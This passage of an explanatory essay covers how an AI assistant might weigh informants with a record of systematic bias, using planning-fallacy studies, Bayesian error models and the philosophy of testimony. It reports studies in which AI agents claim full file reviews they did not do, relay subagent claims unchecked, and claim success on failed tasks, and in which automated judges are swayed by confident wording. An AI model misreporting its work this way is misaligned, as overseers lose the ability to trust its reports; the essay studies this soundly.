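# How AI assistants should weigh informants with a record of systematic bias

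## What a systematically biased informant is

AI assistants work largely from information they get from others. The user describes the job, software tools return results, documents and web pages supply facts, and other AI agents hand over their work. An informant is any person, tool, document or AI agent whose report the assistant uses as evidence. All informants make mistakes, but some repeatedly err in the same direction, and an assistant with access to their past reports can sometimes detect the pattern.

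Suppose a user plans her work with an assistant, and her estimates of how long tasks take are three days too short on average. The assistant knows this from her track record, meaning her past estimates paired with the time each task took. She now says her next task will take ten days, and the assistant has to decide what to believe about the task and what to tell her.

Three days is an average, so one of her tasks may have overrun by a week and another may have finished a day early. The average shortfall is her systematic bias, an error in one direction that averaging more of her reports does not remove. The variation of individual tasks around that average is noise, which goes in both directions and averages out.

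### Bias, noise, ignorance and lying

An informant can be very noisy without being biased. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a book on how people forecast durations, gives the example of two project forecasts, one 10% too high and the other 10% too low. The average error is 10%, but the average bias is zero.

Many real people are like the user in the example. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished before record-keeping ended had forecast 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. Their forecasts were therefore 21.6 days too short on average. The average miss in either direction was 22.6 days, so nearly all of the error came from underestimation. The researchers also asked for a second forecast, assuming everything went as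 badly as it could. These forecasts were only 6.9 days too short on average, but the average miss in either direction was still 23.2 days. Most of the bias was gone, but the forecasts were no more accurate because the students now missed on both sides.

Bias is also different from ignorance. An ignorant informant's reports bear no relation to the truth, so no adjustment can make them useful. The thesis students' forecasts correlated with the actual dates at 0.77, which means that students who named later dates generally did finish later. Their forecasts were systematically off, but a track record can help correct that kind of error.

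An informant is lying only if they don't believe what they say. In a second study, of 104 students and their everyday tasks (essays, bicycle repairs, letters to friends), Buehler and colleagues told some of the students in advance that they would compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Students who privately disbelieved their forecasts should have become more careful when told this, but the warning made no difference. The students expected their tasks to take five or six days, and the tasks took four to five days longer than that. On average, the students were 70–74% sure of finishing on time, but about 40% of the tasks met the forecast. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large public projects may quote low costs and short schedules on purpose, to win political approval. Bias is harder to distinguish from lying in these cases, because such a promoter can have the same track record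 as a sincere optimist.

### Why more reports do not help

A natural response to an unreliable estimate is to collect several and take the average. This works well against noise. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, write the expected squared error of a combined estimate as the sum of a part due to bias and a part due to variance. For a fixed quantity and N informants who share the same bias, have the same variance and err independently around that bias, the expression reduces to

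expected squared error = bias² + variance / N

Suppose the user's estimates are three days too short on average, and her errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of two days. A single estimate then has an expected squared error of 13, which is the squared bias (9) plus the variance (4). If the assistant averages her estimate with those of three equally optimistic colleagues, the expected squared error falls to 9 + 1 = 10. With a hundred such colleagues, it falls to 9.04. The typical miss therefore drops from about 3.6 days to just over 3, and asking more colleagues can't bring it below 3.

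The average of many people's guesses is often remarkably accurate, an effect known as the "wisdom of crowds". The usual explanation is that individual errors cancel, but *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) objects that this simply assumes individuals have no systematic error. Popular accounts tend to leave out this assumption.

Averaging is still worth doing. Davis-Stober and colleagues re-analysed a sports betting experiment that had pushed participants towards biased predictions. The crowd's average was not especially accurate, but it was more accurate than a randomly chosen member's prediction. Because the formula's bias term is the square of the crowd's average bias, adding one informant who leans the other way does more good than adding ten more optimists. Such informants are easy to find for task durations, since observers in a later study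 by Buehler and colleagues overestimated how long other people would take.

### An assistant's informants and how they lean

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should use its own judgement about tool results, documents, search results and input from other AI agents. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should be sceptical of low-quality websites. The document also gives users' instructions more weight than instructions in documents. That ranking is about authority, so a user can be entitled to direct the work and still be wrong, in a predictable direction, about how long it will take. Advice to trust good sources more than bad ones also leaves out the direction of a source's errors, which is the useful part of its track record.

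Users are often optimistic when they estimate their own work, though less uniformly than the thesis students suggest. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed the research and found no general tendency to underestimate. Forecasts for small tasks were about right or even too long, while software projects of at least 100 work hours had a median overrun of about 20%. Some people also adjust their estimates before giving them. One software professional had a gut feeling of 40 hours, remembered that such feelings usually came out too low, and reported 60. If an assistant then added the standard margin for optimists, it would correct for the same bias twice. It needs this person's own track record, based on the estimates she actually gave.

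Among tools, automated judges have a well-measured bias. These are language models that read the log of another model's work and decide whether it completed the task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five of them on the logs of customer-service agents. When a log contained confident completion wording, the judges' score moved 0.27–0.36 points towards "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had done anything. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are old models by now, and such wording may sway newer ones less.

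Retrieved documents reflect the biases of whoever wrote them. For example, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that, as of 2018, no official cost forecast for the Olympic Games had been too high, and that the average overrun was 252% for the Summer Games and 135% for the Winter Games. An assistant that retrieves the budget for a future Games has good reason to expect the actual cost to be higher.

Other AI agents tend to overstate what they have done. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. An agent can also pass on another agent's overstatements.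 Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Likelihood ratios and error models

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how far a report should move a belief. It takes its simplest form in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement:

log-odds after the report = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

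The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, as a report from an ignorant informant should. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

To get the likelihood ratio, the assistant needs an error model of the informant, which is the probability of each possible report given each possible truth. The file-review data nearly supply one. Suppose an assistant hands a review to another agent, which reports that it has read everything. Agents opened every file in 32.1% of runs, so before the report the log-odds that this agent did so are ln(0.321 / 0.679), or about −0.75. Agents that had skipped files explicitly claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time. Smyth and colleagues do not give the corresponding rate for agents that had opened every file,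 so this calculation assumes 100%, the figure most favourable to the report. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.528, or about 1.9, and its logarithm is 0.64. Adding this to the prior log-odds gives −0.11, or a 47% probability that the agent opened every file.

The raw counts give the same answer. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409, and 366 out of 775 is 47%. The agent's assurance therefore raises the probability that it opened every file from about a third to nearly a half, but it is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Smyth and colleagues built their scenarios to be demanding, and on an easier job both the starting probability and the error model would be more favorable.

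Under the same error model, if agents that read everything always say so, an agent that reports a gap certainly has one. A report that goes against an informant's bias deserves more weight than one that agrees with it, and that difference is lost in a single trust score for the informant.

Logarithms are convenient here because independent pieces of evidence add up. Asking the same agent a second time whether it read the files does not add another 0.64, because the two answers are not independent. Whatever produced a false answer the first time will probably produce it again.

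The user with the ten-day task is estimating a number of days rather than answering yes or no, so her error model is a distribution of likely estimates for each possible true duration. These distributions are centred, on average, three days below the true duration. To infer the likely duration from her estimate of ten days, the assistant has to combine this model with what it already knew about such tasks.

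### What the assistant can do with the report

There are four ways to treat the user's ten days as evidence:

- The assistant can accept the estimate at face value and plan for ten days, as if her reports were always right.
- It can ignore the estimate and plan from other evidence, such as how long similar tasks take other people. This amounts to giving her report a likelihood ratio of 1.
- It can discount the estimate, which means giving it less weight while leaving its content as it is. The report still stands for ten days but counts for less, and the plan lands somewhere between ten and the figure the other evidence suggests. On the log-odds scale, discounting shrinks the report's contribution towards zero.
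- It can correct the estimate, replacing it by what her record suggests is true when she reports ten days. That will be a longer figure, and how much longer depends on how many past tasks the record covers and how widely they scatter.

Discounting a report is a suitable response to noise, because a noisy report is weak evidence for its claim. Correction addresses bias by using the direction of the error to adjust the report. Most informants are somewhat noisy and somewhat biased, so an assistant can use both methods.

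Flagging a report means telling the user that its source tends to err in a given direction. An assistant can combine flagging with accepting, ignoring, discounting or correcting the report, because those concern what the assistant believes and flagging concerns what it says. It might put ten days in the calendar, as the user asked, and mention that her last few tasks ran over. It might instead plan for longer, with or without telling her why. Flagging is simple enough when the source is an Olympic budget, but more awkward when the source is the user herself. A model prone to sycophancy (giving a user's beliefs or self-image more support than the evidence warrants) will tend to leave her estimate unchallenged.

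### What the assistant usually does not know

The example so far has given the assistant a proper track record, but in practice it seldom has one. Ground truth, the independently verified answer to check a report against, is the hardest part to get. The user may never mention when a task ended, and if she does, that is another report from the same informant. Even Buehler and colleagues had to rely on the students' own reports of when they finished their everyday tasks. Outcomes also come late. Almost half of those tasks were still unfinished a week after the forecast, although the students had picked tasks they meant to finish within the week. Other AI agents are easier to check if someone reads their logs, which show which files they opened.

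Informants may change what they report when someone can check it. In Advani's customer-service data, agents that had failed at a task claimed success in 45–48% of cases in the airline and retail settings, but in only 3% in the telecom setting, where the simulated customer could verify the state of the system. Telecom is a single setting, though, and it may differ from the other two in ways besides checking.

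Many assistants also start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so they see one estimate of ten days and have nothing to compare it with. Some products carry notes from one conversation to the next, but notes of what the user said become a track record only once somebody adds the outcomes. Even then, the assistant must be sure that the record belongs to the person now typing, and Anthropic says that Claude typically cannot verify who it is speaking with.

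An informant's motives are even harder to establish. They may not matter for a single plan, because an estimate that is three days short needs much the same correction whether the informant was optimistic or deliberately misleading. They begin to matter once the informant finds out about the correction. An honest optimist will probably keep estimating as before, but a contractor who wants the job can take another three days off the next quote to offset the correction.

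## Whether trust should depend on a track record

An assistant that meets a user for the first time has no track record with which to correct her figure of ten days, but it still has to decide how far to believe her. Philosophers have debated this problem since the eighteenth century under the name of testimony, by which they mean anything people tell one another. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs evidence of a speaker's reliability before believing her, and that this evidence must rest on something other than more testimony. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason not to.

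### Hume, Reid and Coady

Hume gives the classic statement of reductionism in *Of Miracles*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He sees no necessary connection between a report and the fact it describes. He argues that people believe witnesses because they have usually found that reports match the facts. They would have no such confidence if experience had not also taught them that most people remember fairly well, tend to tell the truth and are ashamed to be caught lying. Confidence should therefore rise and fall with experience of each kind of report. It should fall when the witnesses are few, contradict one another or have an interest in what they affirm.

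Hume gives an example of systematic bias: in country towns, neighbours spread rumours of marriage whenever two young people of similar standing meet twice. Everyone knows how such rumours start, so sensible people wait for better evidence. Hume's principle that experience justifies the step from report to fact would also support correcting for the bias. If a user's tasks regularly take three days longer than she says, the assistant has grounds to infer about thirteen days when she says ten. Hume does not propose such corrections. He writes that a man known for falsehood has "no manner of authority with us", which amounts to ignoring him.

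Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, thought this account got the psychology backwards. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he compares trust in testimony with perception and attributes both to human nature. People are born disposed to believe what others tell them, which Reid calls the principle of credulity. He argues that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow with age, but children trust without limit and learn from experience where to hold back. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* restates this as a rule to accept other people's assertions, which adults learn to override in particular circumstances. People may learn different exceptions, so two hearers can respond differently to the same report.

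C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), argued against Hume's appeal to experience on the grounds that people have personally checked only a tiny fraction of the reports they rely on. Most of the experience that supposedly shows witnesses to be reliable belongs to other people, and we know of it only because they told us. Tyler Burge, another anti-reductionist, holds that a person may accept whatever someone intelligibly presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, reads Burge as counting only reasons available to the hearer.

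### Fricker's demand for monitoring

Elizabeth Fricker agrees with Coady that nobody can verify testimony as a whole without relying on some of it. But *Against Gullibility* (Fricker, 1994) argues that a hearer needs only grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular matter, which she can often get. Fricker says a general right to believe anyone would be "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

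Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy about a claim if she is sincere and competent, where competence means that the claim would be true if she sincerely asserted it. A hearer may assume sincerity as long as she stays alert for signs of insincerity. She may assume competence too, but only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects she needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances. How long a piece of work takes is surely one of these other subjects, so the user's sincerity would not be enough to make her figure of ten days believable.

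A track record is one way to learn about a speaker's competence, but Fricker does not think it is the best one. An explanation of why the speaker says what she says should override a simple extrapolation from her past. Someone who is notoriously inaccurate can still be right about whether she has a headache, and a dependable person may be less reliable when her emotions are involved. If the assistant knew that the user with the ten-day task forgets to allow for her manager's review, it could add time only to the tasks that need a review, which it could not do from an average of three days alone.

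Critics doubt that monitoring works. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) draws on lie-detection research and concludes that monitoring speakers is about as reliable as trusting them blindly. Herbert argues that monitoring produces mostly true beliefs only where blind trust would as well, because most speakers are honest. The reliability of monitoring is therefore no reason to require it.

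These objections bear mainly on detecting lies. Herbert counts a speaker's track record among the things a monitoring hearer might check, but people who are usually honest can still give biased estimates. The thesis students in Buehler and colleagues' study were apparently sincere, yet their estimates were off by about three weeks. Fricker concedes that honest error is harder to notice than insincerity. An assistant that reads text also can't see a face or hear a voice, and confident wording, one of the cues it still has, misled the automated judges in Advani's tests. A record of past errors is therefore better evidence of honest bias than the speaker's manner.

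### Where a record of bias leaves the disagreement

If the assistant has records of thirty finished tasks that overran by an average of three days, no one in this debate would have it take the ten-day estimate at face value. Hume bases trust itself on such experience. For Reid, it teaches people to hold back, and for Burge, it is a stronger reason not to believe. Fricker explicitly says that people reasonably distrust a speaker with a record of inaccuracy. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater because it cancels the right the hearer would otherwise have to believe the speaker.

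The positions differ on how the assistant should treat a new user's estimate for a large project. On Hume's approach, it would judge the estimate by how accurate such estimates generally are. Coady and Burge would let it believe her, although what it knows about overruns on large projects might already count as a defeater, a reason not to believe her, which would bring their position close to Hume's. Fricker would have it withhold belief until it knows something about her or the task.

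The philosophers disagree again when the record is thin. Suppose the assistant knows of two past tasks, both late. Fricker distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from a circumstance that merely raises the question, and two late tasks look more like the latter. If raising the question is enough to suspend trust, the default right to believe means little, since there is some reason to question almost everybody. If only strong evidence suspends trust, the assistant can still accept the ten-day estimate. None of these philosophers says how much evidence two late tasks provide, which is a statistical matter.

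Another question is whether an assistant must look for a track record. On Herbert's reading of Burge, an assistant that never opens the folder of old timesheets may keep believing the user, because the record is not available to it. Fricker asks hearers to stay alert, but she does not ask them to vet every speaker. She adds that people rightly check more when an error would have serious consequences. That seems a sensible rule for software too, where the developer largely decides whether the assistant looks anything up.

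### Taking someone's word and reading a gauge

Other philosophers object to treating a person's statement as evidence at all. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), and Edward Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), defend the assurance view. On this view, someone who tells you something gives you her word and takes responsibility for its truth. If you believe her and a third person challenges you, you can refer the challenge back to her. A hearer who treats her statement as evidence and works out what it indicates has declined her assurance, even if he arrives at a true belief.

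Edward Craig drew a related distinction in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). An informant, in his narrow sense, is a person who tells you something, while a source of information is anything you can learn a fact from, such as the rings that show a tree's age. A visitor who says that it is raining is an informant, and one who just arrives dripping wet is a source of information. Correcting a user's estimate seems to turn the user from an informant into a source of information. The assistant is told "ten" and infers thirteen, as it might with a thermometer that always reads three degrees too low. Fricker likewise doesn't count it as testimony when people learn by a "barometer" approach, in which they correlate a creature's sounds with the state of the world without regarding it as an agent.

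The objection has some force. If a user estimates ten days for a task and the assistant puts thirteen in her plan, she never got the chance to explain why this task is different. (Testimonial injustice, where prejudice about who the speaker is lowers her credibility, is a further complaint.) But her assurance only makes her responsible for the estimate, not more likely to be right. Jennifer Lackey makes a similar point in *Learning from Words* (2008) with the example of an eavesdropper. The speaker has promised the eavesdropper nothing, yet he has as good a reason to believe her as the person she is talking to. An assistant reading a forwarded email thread is in much the same position as the eavesdropper.

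Correcting a user's estimate also differs from reading a barometer because the assistant has to understand which task she means and what she would count as finishing it, and it starts from her judgement. People also correct their own estimates this way. The software professional who turned a gut feeling of 40 hours into an estimate of 60 was treating her own feeling as a gauge with a known error, which hardly seems disrespectful. The assurance view also suggests a remedy, since the assistant can show the user her record and ask whether this task is different. The objection hardly arises for tools, because nobody gives their word when a search index or a compiler returns a result.

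### Two models of trust under uncertainty

A planning assistant needs degrees of trust, which two Bayesian models provide, one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and the other by Erik Olsson (2011). In each model, a hearer uses one report to update both her belief in the claim and her trust in the source. She doesn't need to know whether the claim is true, because she judges the source by how well its report fits what she already believed. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) calls this expectation-based updating and contrasts it with estimating reliability from known outcomes.

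Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source is either a truth-teller, which is always right, or a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The hearer does not know which she is dealing with. Let h be her probability for the claim, r her probability that the source is a truth-teller, and a the probability that a randomiser would affirm the claim. The model also assumes that whether the claim is true has no bearing on which kind of source it is. After the source affirms the claim, Bayes' rule gives

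probability of the claim = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

probability of a truth-teller = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Suppose a web page states that a software library has dropped a feature. The assistant gives this a 20% chance and thinks it 60% likely that the page is a truth-teller, and a randomiser would make the statement half the time. The statement can then come about in three ways:

- The page is a truth-teller and the claim is true (0.6 × 0.2 = 12%).
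- The page is a randomiser and the claim happens to be true (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4%).
- The page is a randomiser and the claim is false (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%).

Suppose an assistant gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and a web page a 60% chance of being a truth-teller. If the page is not a truth-teller, it asserts the claim half the time, whether or not the claim is true. The chance that the page asserts the claim is then 32%, of which 12 percentage points come from the truth-teller case and 20 from the other. The claim is true in 16 of the 32 points, so once the page asserts it, its probability rises from 20% to 50%. The page is a truth-teller in only 12 of them, so trust in the page falls from 60% to 37.5%. A surprising report thus raises belief in the claim and lowers trust in its source. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) gives the example of a witness who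 says that the earth is flat. The hearer should believe a little more in a flat earth and trust the witness a lot less.

Trust falls whenever h is smaller than a, meaning that the hearer thought the claim was less likely to be true than a randomiser was to assert it. The parameter a can also represent a bias. If an unreliable agent would report success 90% of the time, and trust is again 60%, a report of success has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of success, and an admission of failure has a ratio of 16 in favour of failure. However, the value of a is hard to find. Biedermann (2025), in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, a paper on forensic evidence, doubts that anyone could design an experiment to measure it.

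This model is brittle because it assumes that truth-tellers never err. Merdes and colleagues point out that a source who affirms a claim, denies it and affirms it again cannot be a truth-teller. If the hearer considers all three reports together, her trust in the source drops to zero and her belief in the claim returns to its initial level.

Olsson's model allows for sources that are right some of the time. Reliability is a number x, the probability that the source reports truly, and it runs from 1 (always right) through 0.5 (uninformative) to 0 (always wrong). A source well below 0.5 is an anti-expert, so reliably wrong that its report is evidence for the opposite. The hearer spreads her confidence over all values of x and uses the average, M, to weigh a report:

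probability of the claim = Mh / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h))

She then multiplies the weight of each value of x by xh + (1 − x)(1 − h), the probability of the report if that value were correct, and rescales the weights to add up to one. If a hearer's weights rise in proportion to x, M is two thirds. When she hears a claim she had thought 20% likely, its probability rises to 33% and M falls to 58%.

The single trust score x is the same whether the claim is true or false, so it cannot represent an informant who errs in only one direction, such as an agent that always reports success.

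People seem to reason somewhat like this. In *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015), 91 participants rated their belief in claims from 0 to 10, before and after imagining that a particular speaker made them. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a specialist nurse or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised belief by 1.9 points on average. Unreliable ones lowered it by 0.7, so participants treated them as mild anti-experts, which Bovens and Hartmann's model does not allow. Another 131 participants rated the speakers instead, and their ratings changed differently depending on whether the claim was expected.

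Fricker rejects this use of surprise. She thinks hearers should weigh an incredible claim against the trust they already had in the speaker, without first lowering that trust because the claim is incredible. Lowering it first would count the claim's improbability twice. Both models are consistent with this for a single report, since they use the earlier level of trust to revise belief in the claim. They differ from her view on the next report, which hearers in the models weigh using the reduced trust.

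### What the simulations found

Merdes and colleagues tested both models on artificial data. In each run, a simulated hearer received ten reports from one source about one yes-or-no claim and revised its belief in the claim and its trust in the source after each report. They varied how often the source was right, from never to always, and how often claims of that kind were true, and ran each combination 1,000 times. They compared the two models with a hearer whose trust stayed fixed at 0.66 and with an ideal hearer who knew the source's true reliability.

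When hearers began with no opinion about the claim, both models that revise trust were about as accurate as fixed trust. None of the three handled sources that were usually wrong well, even though Olsson's model can represent such sources. A hearer who starts with some trust mistakes a steady stream of falsehoods for truths. Starting with neither trust nor distrust does not help, because Olsson's hearer learns nothing from any report when M is 0.5.

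The researchers then told the hearers how often such claims were true. Olsson's hearer did noticeably better with anti-experts, though it still made large errors over much of the range. With highly reliable sources and claims that were almost always true or almost always false, it did worse than fixed trust and worse than it had without the extra knowledge. Its expectations were so strong that the reports barely affected its beliefs. Summing up related simulations, Merdes says the strategy fails in unfavourable conditions but beats a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough.

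Part of the trouble comes from revising step by step. After a report arrives, the hearer's opinions about the claim and about the source depend on each other. A hearer who carries forward only the two updated figures loses that connection, and the order of the reports then wrongly affects the result. Merdes and colleagues note that a hearer can avoid this by keeping every report and recalculating from the start. But her conclusion about the claim then depends permanently on the trust she began with, so she has not really learned whom to trust.

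### A source's average and a single report

How likely a report is to be right depends on how probable its claim was beforehand, as well as on the source's track record. Biedermann imagines an examiner who reports a match in 90% of the cases where two items have matching features, and in 5% of the cases where they do not. If the chance of matching features was about 11% before the examiner reported a match, the report has only a 69% chance of being correct. By the same formula, the same examiner's report would have a 95% chance of being correct if the prior chance had been 50%.

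Biedermann calls it the "accuracy fallacy" to treat a source's hit rate as the probability that a particular report is right. An assistant may reasonably doubt an improbable report from a good source, but it would make the reverse mistake if it took that doubt alone as a sign that the source had become worse. The assistant also has to judge whether the present case resembles those in the record. For example, a user's history with short reports may be a poor guide to her first grant application.

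### When the hearer is the one who is wrong

Expectation-based updating assumes that the hearer's expectations are roughly right. Hume thinks an Indian prince "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost, since nothing in his experience resembled it. But the accounts were true, and if the prince had followed either Bayesian model, he would have lowered his trust in the travellers who gave them.

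The effect can build up. Suppose a diagnostic tool that never errs runs four fresh tests and reports each time that a disk is failing. The assistant had put the chance of a failing disk at 5% and gives the tool the same initial trust as in the example of Olsson's model. Updating step by step with his equations produces these figures:

| Reports received | Probability that the disk is failing | Trust in the tool (M) |
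|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 67% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 52% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 43% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 37% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 31% |

After two correct reports, the assistant's trust in the tool has fallen below 50%, so it treats the tool as an anti-expert and counts further correct reports as evidence against the truth. After four correct reports, it is slightly more confident that the disk is sound than it was at the start. Weighing all four reports together would have given 21%, which is better but still far too low for a tool that is always right.

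If an assistant is wrong about a disk and records each disagreement with a diagnostic tool as the tool's error, the resulting track record will make the tool look biased. The same could happen to a news site that reports events from after the assistant's training data ends. The assistant cannot tell from such a record whether the source is repeatedly wrong or is correctly contradicting the assistant's own mistakes. To find out, it needs a check that does not depend on its own opinion, such as having someone test the disk on another machine.

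## Estimating a bias from past reports

Suppose the assistant finds timesheets for the user with the ten-day task, and they show how long eight of her past tasks took. Her estimates fell short by 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 days. The average shortfall is three days, but with only eight tasks, some of that could be bad luck.

### Bias in numerical reports

The simplest model for a numerical report is

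report = truth + bias + noise

Once a task is finished, the assistant knows both the report and the truth. The difference between them is the error, which is the user's bias plus the noise of that task. Her eight errors average −3 days, with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of two days).

To allow for luck, the assistant starts from a prior, meaning what it would believe about her bias before seeing any of her tasks. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a variance of 4, so that a bias of two days in either direction would be unremarkable. If bias and noise both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

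estimated bias = n × average error / (n + noise variance / prior variance)

variance of the estimate = 1 / (1 / prior variance + n / noise variance)

where n is the number of past tasks. The two variances happen to be equal here, so the prior has the same effect as one extra task that she estimated perfectly. Her estimated bias is therefore −24 / 9, or −2.67 days, with a variance of 0.44. Statisticians call this pull towards the prior value shrinkage, and it is strongest when the record is short:

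| Past tasks, with an average error of −3 days | Estimated bias | Variance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | 2.00 | −4.3 to 1.3 |
| 2 | −2.00 | 1.33 | −4.3 to 0.3 |
| 8 | −2.67 | 0.44 | −4.0 to −1.4 |
| 30 | −2.90 | 0.13 | −3.6 to −2.2 |

The philosophers left open how much two late tasks prove, and the second row gives one answer. If the tasks were three days late on average, the probability that the user tends to underestimate is already about 96%. The size of her bias is much less certain and could be anywhere from almost nothing to about four days.

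If people who do similar work usually run two days over, a prior with a mean of −2 makes more sense than one with a mean of zero. Two late tasks then give an estimate of −2.67, the same as eight tasks did with a mean of zero.

### How many cases it takes

How many past reports an assistant needs to detect a bias depends on how large the bias is compared with the noise. A common standard accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no bias and asks for an 80% chance of noticing one that exists. It requires roughly

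n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × noise variance / bias²

With noise of two days, detecting a one-day bias takes about 31 tasks. Detecting a three-day bias takes about 4 tasks, and detecting a half-day bias takes about 126. The formula assumes the assistant already knows the noise variance. If the assistant has to estimate that too, it needs a few more tasks.

Few users will supply 31 estimates with known outcomes, so small biases in people will mostly go unnoticed. Software produces reports faster, but its reports can be very noisy. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) compared an automated system's quality scores for 75 medical research skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, with the consensus of experts. The system's scores were 1.4 points lower on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of 14.8 points, and a significance test found no bias in either direction. But by the formula above, a test with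 75 cases would miss a real bias of three points more than half the time, and confirming a bias of 1.4 points would take nearly 900 cases.

An assistant can use an informant's record before the estimated bias is statistically significant, because the shrunken estimate stays close to the prior when the evidence is weak. Significance tests also produce false alarms when an assistant has many informants, since testing forty unbiased ones at the 5% level will flag about two as biased.

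### Yes-or-no reports

When an agent reports only whether it has finished a job, there is no number to subtract. The assistant can instead count how often each report followed each truth. Suppose someone has checked 40 of an agent's past jobs:

| | Agent reported "finished" | Agent reported "unfinished" |
|---|---|---|
| Job was finished | 19 | 1 |
| Job was unfinished | 12 | 8 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the agent's reporting rates for finished or unfinished jobs, and the two rows together make up its error model. The agent reported "finished" for 95% of finished jobs and 60% of unfinished ones, so a "finished" report favours a finished job by a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. It reported "unfinished" for 40% of unfinished jobs and 5% of finished ones, so an "unfinished" report favours an unfinished job by a ratio of 8.

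The factor of 8 depends heavily on the single case in the top right cell. If that cell had been empty, the factor would have been infinite, and the assistant would have treated every admission of failure as proof. Shrinkage helps here too. A simple version adds one imaginary case to each cell, which lowers the factor from 8 to 4.5.

People find such tables surprisingly hard to learn from experience. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, asked 123 American adults to judge whether a blue or a green policy was better for an imaginary planet. In each round, participants saw how five experts at a news station voted, rated their own confidence and then learned the right answer. They spent 28 rounds with each of four stations, whose experts voted for blue at these rates:

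| Station | When blue was better | When green was better |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 25% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 75% |
| Blue-biased | 90% | 50% |

The opposite station is an anti-expert, so anyone who inverts its votes can learn as much from them as from the helpful station's votes. On average, participants learned to do this, and by the end they were almost as accurate with the opposite station as with the helpful one.

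Participants did much worse with the blue-biased station. When its experts split three to two for blue, the chance that blue was better was only 19%, because a good blue policy would normally have won four or five votes. Participants' average answer was close to 50%. Most treated this station much like the unbiased ones.

In a second experiment, 111 other adults saw the votes of an independent panel of five experts, each right 75% of the time, instead of the right answer. These participants at first believed the opposite station and scored below chance, and on average they showed no sign of noticing the blue bias. The votes did contain evidence of the bias, since the ideal Bayesian learner that Schulz and colleagues simulated performed only slightly worse with this noisier feedback.

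In the first experiment, a simple tally would have been enough to estimate the bias. Green was better in about 14 of the 28 rounds, and about half of the roughly 70 votes in those rounds went to blue. Participants had to remember these counts, but an assistant with a log can add them up.

### Exaggeration

Some informants have no average bias and are still wrong in a predictable way. Imagine a market newsletter that forecasts a 10% rise in months when prices go up by 5%, and a 10% fall in months when they go down by 5%. Its errors average zero, so subtracting a constant would not improve it. The assistant can fit a line to past cases instead:

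truth = a + b × report

For the newsletter, a is 0 and b is 0.5, so the assistant should halve every forecast. For a user whose tasks always take 50% longer than she estimates, b would be 1.5, and the correction grows with the estimate.

A slope below 1 does not prove exaggeration, because random error in the estimates also lowers the slope. If an unbiased user's tasks last ten days on average, with a variance of 16, and her estimates have a noise variance of 4, the fitted slope will be 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.8. When she estimates five days, the task takes six on average, because an unusually low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

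The line predicts well as long as new tasks resemble the old ones. If the user moves to a job where most tasks take a month, the old line will wrongly pull her estimates towards ten days. Her error model, which describes her reports given the truth, is more likely to still hold in the new job. The assistant can combine it with expectations about the new tasks.

### What spoils a record

An assistant may look up outcomes only when a report seems suspicious. Suppose it checks the estimates of the unbiased user just described only when they are about five days, because those look too short. The estimates it checks will be one day too short on average, although she has no bias.

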